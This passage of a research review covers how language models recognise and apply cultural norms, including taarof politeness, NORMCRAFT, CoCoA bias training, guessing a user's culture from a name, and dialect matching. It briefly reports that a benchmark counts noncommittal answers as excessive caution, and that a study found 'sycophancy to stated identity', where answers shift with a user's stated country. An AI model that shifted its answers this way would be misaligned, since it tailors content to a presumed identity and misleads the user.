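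Software can also make up for weak control. A developer could check the endings with a simple program and have the model try again after a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 47% chance of passing and the check is reliable, three attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. This meets the requirement for output range without teaching the model anything about Korea.

### The Persian art of taarof

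Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers and refusals they may not mean literally. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can practise taarof. In each of 450 scenarios, they gave the model a role, a setting and an opening remark, and asked it to reply. Taarof was expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest, as when an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and the boss should accept it.

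GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. Heritage speakers have a family connection to the language but are not native speakers.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
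| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Any of the non-Iranians could have written "No, please, let me pay", so range of expression can't explain their low score. Many didn't recognise the ritual. When a host in one scenario said "I won't take no for an answer", a participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Others avoided taarof because it felt rude or insincere to them. The models can also write a polite refusal, and they scored about the same as this group.

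Llama 3 was often polite in the wrong way. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of its replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required. It tended to accept offers at once and thank people for compliments that it should have played down.

The models also had knowledge that they weren't using. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's by 33 points, although the translations contained no new information about taarof. Persian may have cued the norm itself or set phrases for following it, and the scores don't show which.

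Training helped a great deal. The researchers held back 78 scenarios that called for taarof and tested a small version of Llama 3 on them.

| Method | Successful replies out of 78 |
|---|---|
| No help | 29 |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 45 |
| Fine-tuning on suitable replies | 46 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 62 |

Twelve examples did almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning, which again suggests that the model could already write such replies. Training on pairs brought the model close to the native speakers' 82%. The model also improved slightly where taarof was out of place (from 17 to 19 of 27), so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. But GPT-4 wrote some of the training pairs and also judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's version of taarof.

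A reply can also follow the norm for a bad reason. When a woman in one scenario offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o's reply correctly insisted on paying, but explained that the man customarily covers the meal. The model hadn't been assigned a male role, and the norm would also have applied to a woman. Checking only whether the reply insisted on paying would miss this error.

These results suggest that models fail at taarof mainly because they don't recognise when it applies. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't test whether a model follows the norm when the prompt states it. They also asked for only one reply, while real taarof can go back and forth several times. Keeping it up, or noticing when the other person really means no, may be harder than refusing once.

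### Knowing a norm and applying it

*CultureForest* (2026) tested how well models apply norms, using 5,378 questions about everyday behaviour in 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms. The strongest models chose the right answer from four options more than 90% of the time. When they had to judge each option separately, they got all four right for only 25% to 53% of questions.

Much of this drop comes from the scoring. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only 52% of the time, if its errors were independent. Still, stating the three norms in the prompt improved the models' judgements but didn't remove the difficulty, so the models evidently had trouble applying norms as well as recalling them. The models were judging other people's behaviour, though, so these results don't show whether a model can write in a particular form.

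The open-ended answers are more relevant to writing. The strongest models followed the strictest norms 53% to 70% of the time and broke them about 0.5% of the time or less. The remaining answers neither followed nor broke the norm. *CultureForest* treats this as excessive caution. That may be right in some cases, but a good answer doesn't have to address every norm that could apply; for example, advice on how to greet a colleague in Kabul may not need to cover bargaining.

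### NORMCRAFT

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to work out which norms apply to a request and a second, unchanged model to write the answer using those norms. For example, when a user asks about sunscreen, the second model might add advice about suitable clothing once it has the local norm.

The norm-finder is a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,290 scenarios, built from 610 norms across 124 countries and regions. In some scenarios somebody follows the norm, in others somebody breaks it, and in the rest nobody has acted yet. The model had to output the norm in each case, so it couldn't treat whatever people did as customary.

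The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, an existing benchmark with a reference norm for each question. A smaller Qwen3.5 model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the answers. *Coverage* is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference norm. *Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged over all answers.

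| Help for the writer | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Stored norms, retrieved by keyword | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Stored norms, retrieved by meaning | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| Reasoning before answering | 57.6% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning the writer itself | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Norms from the untrained 9-billion model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| The same, with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
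| Norms from the untrained 4-billion model | 75.4% | 47.3% |
| Norms from the trained model (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |

The first row and the NORMCRAFT row use the same writer, but its coverage is 24 points higher with NORMCRAFT. The writer could evidently express the norms once it had them, so the main obstacle was finding the relevant norm rather than a narrow range of outputs. When the writer instead got three norms retrieved from the norm-finder's training data, it did slightly worse than with no help. A library that covered these questions better might have worked.

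Most of the gain didn't depend on the training. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model in the table is the same released model as the writer. When the researchers asked it for the norms in a separate step and then gave them back to it, coverage rose to 75.4%, almost as high as with NORMCRAFT. The writer therefore already had most of the knowledge it needed but wasn't using it. The training improved faithfulness more than coverage, meaning the answers contained fewer norms that didn't match the reference.

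However, part of the gain may come from the norm-finder's instructions, which for most of the questions said that the behaviour in question broke a cultural norm. A writer given only the user's question would have had to infer this. The writer was also limited to 256 tokens per answer. On another benchmark, CultureBank, where it could write up to 1,536 tokens, its coverage was 81.3% without help and 81.6% with it. With enough space, the writer usually mentioned a relevant norm without help, though among many others that didn't match the reference.

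Two people checked answers to a sample of 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written each one. They put coverage at 51% for the writer alone and 73% with NORMCRAFT, so the main gain doesn't depend on the automatic judge. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model with three examples reached 75%, but with only 50 questions, the 2-point difference could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from 14 points in favour of the examples to 10 in favour of NORMCRAFT). The check supports giving the writer relevant norms, but doesn't show that training a model to find them works better than giving an untrained model three examples.

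The writer model's own ability still made some difference. Zhang and colleagues gave the trained model's norms to fourteen writer models of different sizes, and all of them improved. The norms narrowed the coverage gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models from 36 points to 13 (65.6% against 78.9%). Both models had the same norms, so the remaining gap must reflect how well each used them.

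But these tests place few demands on form. An answer counts as covering a norm if it states the norm in plain prose, even if it doesn't follow the norm itself. A model could get full marks for telling the niece that Koreans apologise before they refuse, even if it then wrote her a message that refuses in the first line. With norms from Claude Opus 5.5, about 16% of answers still missed the reference norm, either because Claude hadn't supplied it or because the writer had left it out. Expression failure for this kind of advice is therefore probably below 16%, far lower than for *haeyo*.

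### When training narrows the range

The researchers fine-tuned the writer itself on the same scenarios as the norm-finder, but with model-written answers in place of norms. It became somewhat better at open-ended cultural advice, but its accuracy on 2,315 multiple-choice questions from school social studies fell from 94.0% to 83.5%. The unchanged writer scored 97.7% when given NORMCRAFT's norms.

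Zhang and colleagues found that the fall was mostly due to errors in answer format. After being trained to write advice, the model no longer answered reliably in the form the test required, though it probably still contained the knowledge to answer most of the questions. Similarly, Adilazuarda and colleagues found that training on etiquette stories left a model unable to give usable answers to most multiple-choice questions.

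This is good evidence that a model's range of outputs can shrink while its knowledge stays roughly the same, and that the knowledge doesn't then make up for the lost range. How much the loss matters depends on who or what reads the answer. The test's scoring program searches the response for one of the options and, if it finds none, picks the one spelled most like the response. A human grader might well recognize the right idea in the same response.

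### Writing that becomes more alike

Language models can also narrow the range of what people write, even when those people know their own culture well. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an early experiment on this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received automatic suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

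The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity in meaning from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is identical. They also moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians'. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, which is only slightly better than guessing "Indian" every time, since 55% of the writers with suggestions were Indian.

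Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. Some of what was lost was specific detail. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another writing with them described a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

The participants still knew how their families celebrate. But the model supplied, on average, about half the text of the Indian participants' essays, and accepting a bland phrase takes less effort than typing a precise one. The writers' cultural knowledge therefore didn't keep their essays from becoming bland.

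This is a weaker argument about what models can write. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the system beforehand, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the preceding text gave it an Indian context, so the experiment mainly shows the model's default behavior. It also didn't test whether the results suited their readers. An Indian manager might prefer the more American email or find it cold, but the researchers didn't ask any.

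Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o or to short suggestions. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) examined the same question in complete drafts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing converged even when they used models from different companies. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), having a model rewrite research abstracts weakened the traces of each author's native language. The drop was larger than the difference between abstracts from before and after language models became common. The study calls this an upper bound, since real authors don't all have the same model rewrite everything. Such default habits may also help explain why some models write stereotyped stories when a prompt names a country.

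### Which forms need a separate requirement

If output range means control of form, the evidence supports treating it as a separate requirement from cultural knowledge for speech levels and answer formats. Models in the Korean experiment often failed even when they were told exactly what to do. Fine-tuning made a model worse at giving multiple-choice answers, with no sign that it had lost the underlying facts. More knowledge about the culture would not have addressed the problem in either case.

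For ritual politeness and plain advice about norms, by contrast, the evidence indicates that models go wrong mostly because they don't recall the norm or see that it applies. Any current model can easily write a single polite refusal in English or a sentence about modest clothing. The same is probably true of indirect refusals like the niece's, since putting an apology first takes no special skill, but none of these experiments tested this. They also didn't test dialect, which, like Javanese registers, depends heavily on vocabulary.

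A thick output can also mean one with depth of cultural meaning, which remains largely untested. Coverage measures whether a norm appears in an answer, and the taarof test measures whether a reply makes the expected move. A reply can pass either test and still sound stiff. When a professor offered the small Llama the better chair, the trained model replied that it was "an honor to meet with you in such a fine room". GPT-4 accepted this, but some Iranians might find it overdone.

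Cultural knowledge can sometimes help a model work around a limited range of outputs. A model that gets 83% of *haeyo* endings right would complete a four-sentence message without a mistake 47% of the time, but a two-sentence message 69% of the time. Knowledge of which parts of a polite refusal are essential can let the model shorten the message to the apology and the refusal. However, a very short message may seem curt to an older relative.

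The speech-level results also show only that models break the rule, not whether doing so spoils the message. To test this, researchers could take a well-judged refusal with correct *haeyo* endings throughout, change one ending to *hapsyo* in one copy and to *hae* in another, and ask older Korean readers how they would feel about receiving each version. If the readers forgave the slip because the apology was well put, cultural knowledge would have made up for an error in form.

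## Can a fixed rule replace attention to the user's intent?

Even a model that has learned the relevant norms and can write in every form they call for needs a way to determine how far the local culture should shape each reply. A fixed rule would remove the need to judge each request separately. The model could always favour the culture the user seems to come from, or always stay neutral between cultures, as many methods for reducing bias aim to do.

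### Always local

Suppose a woman in Busan asks in Korean what to take to a friend's housewarming in Lyon. A model that always favours Korean culture might suggest toilet paper, a traditional housewarming gift in Korea, which would puzzle her French friend. Her question is about France, even though she is asking in Korean from Busan.

The rule also fails when the user's language suggests the wrong country. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts a test for AI agents to other languages, includes a question about returning bottles on a road trip. For the Korean version, the editors replaced the American highways, units and recycling scheme with Korean ones. That suits most Korean speakers, but a Korean living in Michigan needs the American answer. The paper acknowledges that a plain translation that kept the American roads would be realistic for expats.

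Local users can dislike the rule too. Under *MENLO* (2025), a guide for rating answers in 47 languages, a response gets a low score if it over-explains basic local knowledge to locals. The niece in Seoul doesn't need a paragraph on respect for elders. Users may also know the local custom but not want to follow it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gives the example of a guest in Brazil who is offered coffee late in the day. Hospitality is a reason to accept, but the guest may want to avoid caffeine, and a model that always recommends the custom wouldn't help them decline politely.

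*Same question, different history* (2026) found that models emphasize different inventors depending on the language of the question. Hearing about Alexander Popov, the Russian pioneer of radio, may serve a Russian user well, as the study accepts. But the user can't tell from the answer that it depends on the language, and a student writing an essay on who invented radio also needs the rival claims.

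Some tests can't distinguish this rule from real understanding. A model that always picked the local option would get a perfect score on the questions Veselovsky and colleagues used to measure the localization gap, but it would still advise the woman from Busan to take toilet paper to Lyon.

### Always neutral

A rule of neutrality fails when a difference between groups matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault.

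Their own test has eight sets of questions. Half of the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. In one, a shop bans headwear at work, and the model has to say whether the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

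*difference awareness* = correct answers where groups differ ÷ all questions where groups differ

*contextual awareness* = correct answers where groups differ ÷ (those answers + distinctions drawn where groups don't differ)

A model that always stays neutral and a model that always draws a distinction between groups both fail to do well on difference awareness and contextual awareness together. On a test with 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and 1,000 that don't, the always-neutral model scores 0 for difference awareness. The model that always draws a distinction, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness.

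Models from 2024 leaned towards neutrality. GPT-4o and a small Gemma model were nearly perfect on two popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. When Wang and colleagues told three of the larger models to be unbiased, difference awareness fell on almost every set of questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. The questions are mostly about American law and society, so they test whether neutrality works as a rule better than they test knowledge of other cultures.

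*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of such failures. It proposes that models may be able to recognise the differences but replace a hard question about fairness with an easier one. If so, neutrality is itself a fixed rule that models have learned.

Google's Gemini became notorious for generating pictures of racially diverse Nazis, a failure caused by adding variety where it conflicted with the request. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, announced that Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people because some were inaccurate or even offensive. Google had wanted the pictures to show a range of people, but its approach "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", according to the company's explanation quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected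 for diversity*.

### CoCoA: different behaviour with and without a cue

*CoCoA*, published in August 2026, trains a model to switch between the two rules. It uses pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a cultural cue, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink", and one without, such as "Alone at home, drinking". The model scores the same two endings for both sentences, such as *sikhye* (a sweet Korean rice drink) and espresso. It should prefer *sikhye* for the first sentence and have no preference for the second.

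Espresso is a far commoner word than *sikhye*, so a model would tend to favour it anywhere. The researchers correct for this by subtracting how likely the item is with no sentence in front of it:

*s*(item) = log *P*(item | sentence) − log *P*(item)

The *Cultural Bias Score* then compares every local item with every item from the other culture:

*Cultural Bias Score* = 100 × comparisons won by the other culture's item ÷ all comparisons

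The ideal is 0 after a Korean cue and 50 without a cue. The following invented example uses two Korean drinks and two Western ones after the Korean cue.

| Drink | log *P* after the sentence | log *P* alone | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sikhye* | −8 | −14 | 6 |
| *Sujeonggwa* (cinnamon punch) | −12 | −15 | 3 |
| Espresso | −6 | −10 | 4 |
| Lemonade | −9 | −11 | 2 |

After the correction, espresso beats *sujeonggwa* but loses to *sikhye*, and lemonade loses to both. The Western drinks win one comparison in four, so the score is 25. Without the correction, it would be 75. Yet the model is still about seven times as likely to write "espresso" as "sikhye" (*e*² ≈ 7.4). The score therefore measures how a sentence changes the model's preferences, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the model would name the Korean drink. Likewise, a score of 50 without a cue means the sentence itself shifts the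 model towards neither culture, but the model may still write one culture's items much more often.

Training relies on two losses, which are penalties that the model learns to reduce. Both depend on the gap between the two items' scores:

*loss with a cue* = −log σ(*s*(local) − *s*(other))

*loss without a cue* = ((*s*(local) − *s*(other)) ÷ *κ*)²

The first penalty is 0.13 when the local item leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the two are level and 2.13 when the local item trails by 2. The second, in which *κ* is a fixed scale, grows whenever either item leads. A model can't satisfy both by raising *sikhye* everywhere, because the same pair appears in both kinds of sentence. (A third, smaller term keeps the model's preferences without a cue from drifting too far from where they began.)

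The researchers trained four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters in ten language settings and tested them on sentences and items held back from training. On average, the score with a cue fell from 43 to 24, and the score without one was 50.2. The models' general abilities hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers adapted two methods for removing social stereotypes. BiasUnlearn trains a model to forget one-sided preferences, and BiasEdit alters the model's weights to even them out. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

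| Method | Five languages, with a cue | Five languages, no cue | Korean, with a cue | Korean, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| BiasUnlearn | 37.6 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 49.3 |
| BiasEdit | 33.3 | 34.3 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| CoCoA | 9.0 | 48.2 | 3.6 | 51.3 |

In Korean, the original model was almost perfectly balanced without a cue. Its fault was that its output hardly changed when a user asked for something Korean.

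The two older methods behaved much like the two fixed rules. Across the five languages, the original model tended to favour local items when there was no cue. BiasUnlearn moved it towards balance by making Western items more competitive, but it did the same in sentences with a cue, where the score got worse. In Korean, BiasEdit made the model favour Korean items almost equally whether or not the sentence called for them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods because they were trained only on sentences without a cue, which gave no examples of when a preference is right.

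Removing the second loss is a better test of the always-local rule. Averaged over all ten settings, Llama's score with a cue was then 13.4, slightly better than the 15.0 it got with both losses. But its score without a cue fell to 37.0, so the model was favouring local items unprompted. Including the second loss restored balance and reduced accuracy with a cue very little.

Asking for a culture in the prompt didn't have the same effect. When the researchers told Llama that it was a person with the relevant cultural background, the score with a cue barely changed (36.4 to 36.2), and the score without one fell further below 50 (43.4 to 40.5). This version of Llama had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain the first result, although Qwen3-8B had been and behaved much the same.

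The average of 50.2 makes the balance look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. CoCoA's scores without a cue ranged from 36.0 (Llama in Vietnamese) to 58.6 (Mistral in Korean). The researchers adjusted the training weights in 7 of the 40 combinations of model and language, where the default left the balance too far off. For Llama, the gap without a cue shrank in only 54% of individual pairs.

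### From recognising a cue to understanding a request

CoCoA's cues are explicit, and the model's task is to finish a sentence with a name, food, place or similar item. CoCoA always contrasts a local item with a Western one, so a model could pass even if it couldn't tell Korean desserts from Japanese ones. The researchers acknowledge these limits.

Native speakers sorted the sentences into those where only local items would be appropriate and all the others, with no category for sentences that call for the other culture's item. "My Korean aunt is tired of *sikhye* and wants to try something French" contains a strong Korean cue, but the right answer is French. Training a model towards either the local item or a balance between the two cultures would be wrong for this sentence.

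The same cue can also accompany different intents. "Korean dessert drink" could come from someone planning a traditional birthday, a diabetic looking for something to avoid, or a café owner in Milan who wants a Korean drink that Italians will buy. All three need the model to recognise that the request concerns Korea, and CoCoA improves that recognition. But they need to hear different things about *sikhye*, and a preference between two words can't capture those differences.

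### Guessing a culture from a name

Many requests contain no explicit cue, so a model that follows a local rule has to guess the culture. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined guesses from first names. The researchers wrote prompts that began with "My name is" and one of 900 common names from 30 countries, followed by general questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer leaned towards the culture the name came from, and the researchers subtracted the rate for prompts without a name. The judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Names matter in practice because chatbots with a memory often store them. According to OpenAI research that the study cites, the user's name is the most common item in ChatGPT's memory.

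When the user's name came from a given culture, the share of answers leaning towards that culture rose from 0.1% to about 5% for clothing and from about 6% to 10% for traditions. Japanese, Korean and Indian names had much larger effects than these averages, and Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had smaller ones.

The models presumed a culture less often for names that several cultures share (4% of responses) than for distinctive names (7%), which is sensible. But their presumptions favoured the dominant culture. For "Jun", they made Japanese suggestions at a rate of 19.5%, Chinese ones at 10.1% and Filipino ones at 2.8%. When asked directly where names came from, the models listed Canada as a possible origin for nearly all the Canadian names, but chose another country when they could give only one.

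That choice may be perfectly reasonable. There are many more Marks in the United States than in Canada, so "American" is the better guess for a Mark. The harm comes from acting on the guess. Suppose a local suggestion brings a benefit *b* if the presumption is right and a cost *c* if it is wrong, and let *p* be the probability that it is right. Then presuming is worthwhile only if

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

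If a wrong guess annoys people three times as much as a right one pleases them, the model should be more than 75% sure before acting on a guess. The relevant probability is that Takashi wants a Japanese suggestion, not that he is Japanese, and it depends on his question. It may be fairly high if he asks what to cook for his grandmother, and very low if he asks what to wear to a job interview in Chicago.

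Given other evidence, names look like a weak basis for any general claim. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of signalling who a user is across seven models, on writing and advice tasks. The cues had broadly similar effects, but the differences were large enough to change conclusions about bias, so a finding based on names might not hold for a stated identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that even factual answers can vary with how people write.

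A user's stated country strongly affects models' answers, but models can apply it just as mechanically. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that stating a country made all three models' answers more collectivist, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. One model's answers shifted with the stated country regardless of the language the user wrote in, which the study calls "sycophancy to stated identity". A user who mentions their nationality only because it affects their visa might then get advice to defer more to their parents.

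Models also make the opposite mistake. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gave models names, phone numbers and postal codes as cues, and found that the models could infer the cultural context but didn't use it in their replies. Developers can't correct both mistakes by making a model more, or less, responsive to culture overall.

### Replying in the user's dialect

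Dialect is a good test of whether users welcome this kind of adaptation, because it is visible in every message they write. Researchers in two American studies put this question to speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans use.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations. Most wanted either standard American English or an option to switch between it and African American English. They favoured standard American English for email and other formal settings. In text messages, where people write more casually, they were more open to having the model detect and match their dialect automatically.

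A lack of ability doesn't explain this caution. In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged how three models continued real speech and social media posts, without knowing who or what had written each passage. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.01 for sounding like something a Black American would say, while the real speech scored 0.39. A score above that of real speech may mean the model is overdoing the dialect. The judges didn't find most of the models' text mocking, though Llama's continuations of posts scored near the scale's midpoint (0.14, against −0.79 for the real posts). Still, these models could write in the dialect, and people wanted to decide for themselves when the models should use it.

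In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) observed what people did as well as what they said they wanted. Participants watched a short video and answered difficult questions about its details, with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using standard English and the other using the participant's own variety. On average, the 498 speakers of African American English trusted the standard assistant more, found it less frustrating and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. These differences were small (0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations), but participants preferred the standard assistant more clearly when asked to choose (0.44).

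The 487 participants who used queer slang were more divided. They felt more socially connected to the assistant that used slang ("I enjoy being called diva!") but found it more frustrating, and they had no overall preference. The abstract reports that they too relied more on standard English, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants in both groups felt that the assistant was mocking them. One thought queer slang was out of place in a quiz about a video, saying "there's a time and a place to use it".

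Basoah and colleagues used prepared phrases in a single, rather dry task, so their results don't show that people would reject dialect in a friendly chat. Together with the survey, though, the results count against a rule of always matching the user. Writing in a dialect shows the model how a person speaks, which is different from asking it to speak that way. The same may apply to cultural style in general. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* recommends adapting drafts to the user's cultural background, since drafts in an unfamiliar style influenced people's writing most, but it leaves open how different groups would feel about this.

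### Training on social intentions

If no fixed rule works, models might learn to infer intentions instead. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* takes this approach, on the theory that people learn a culture partly by working out what others intend. A large Llama model played both characters in invented scenes, such as two people meeting in a teahouse in Suzhou, each with a private goal. A model then labelled the intention behind each turn and noted whether it reflected a cultural expectation. One label describes showing polite interest in a colleague's project while staying humble, as Chinese custom expects towards someone senior.

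The researchers trained smaller models on the conversations, the labels or both. They tested the models by having them answer 44 questions from the World Values Survey in the role of real respondents from Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how far the spread of the model's answers was from the spread of the respondents' answers (0 is a perfect match).

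| Training data | Answers matching the real person's | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 0.601 |
| Mathematical conversations | 32.6% | 0.582 |
| Intentions only | 31.2% | 0.604 |
| Social conversations only | 34.5% | 0.570 |
| Social conversations and intentions | 39.7% | 0.511 |

The labels alone didn't improve the model, but adding them to the conversations brought a further 5 points. This may mean that a model learns from an intention only when it can also learn how people act on it. However, the combined version had more material to learn from than either part, and many of the labels state a cultural norm outright, so the model may have learned from the norms and not from the intentions. Llama-3.1-8B also improved the most of the seven models tested, while a Qwen model of similar size didn't improve on the English questions.

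The test is also less independent than it looks. The researchers gave the large model information from a cultural map based on the World Values Survey to make the characters behave like people from their countries. The smaller models may therefore have learned some of the survey's information about each country from the conversations.

The study also did not measure whether a model serves a user better, since it scored only agreement with survey answers. The intentions it teaches belong to invented characters and are mostly what anyone in their position would want, like making a good impression on a senior colleague. A model trained on a thousand typical Korean refusals would learn to give an excuse, and only the niece's request indicates that the excuse should be left out.
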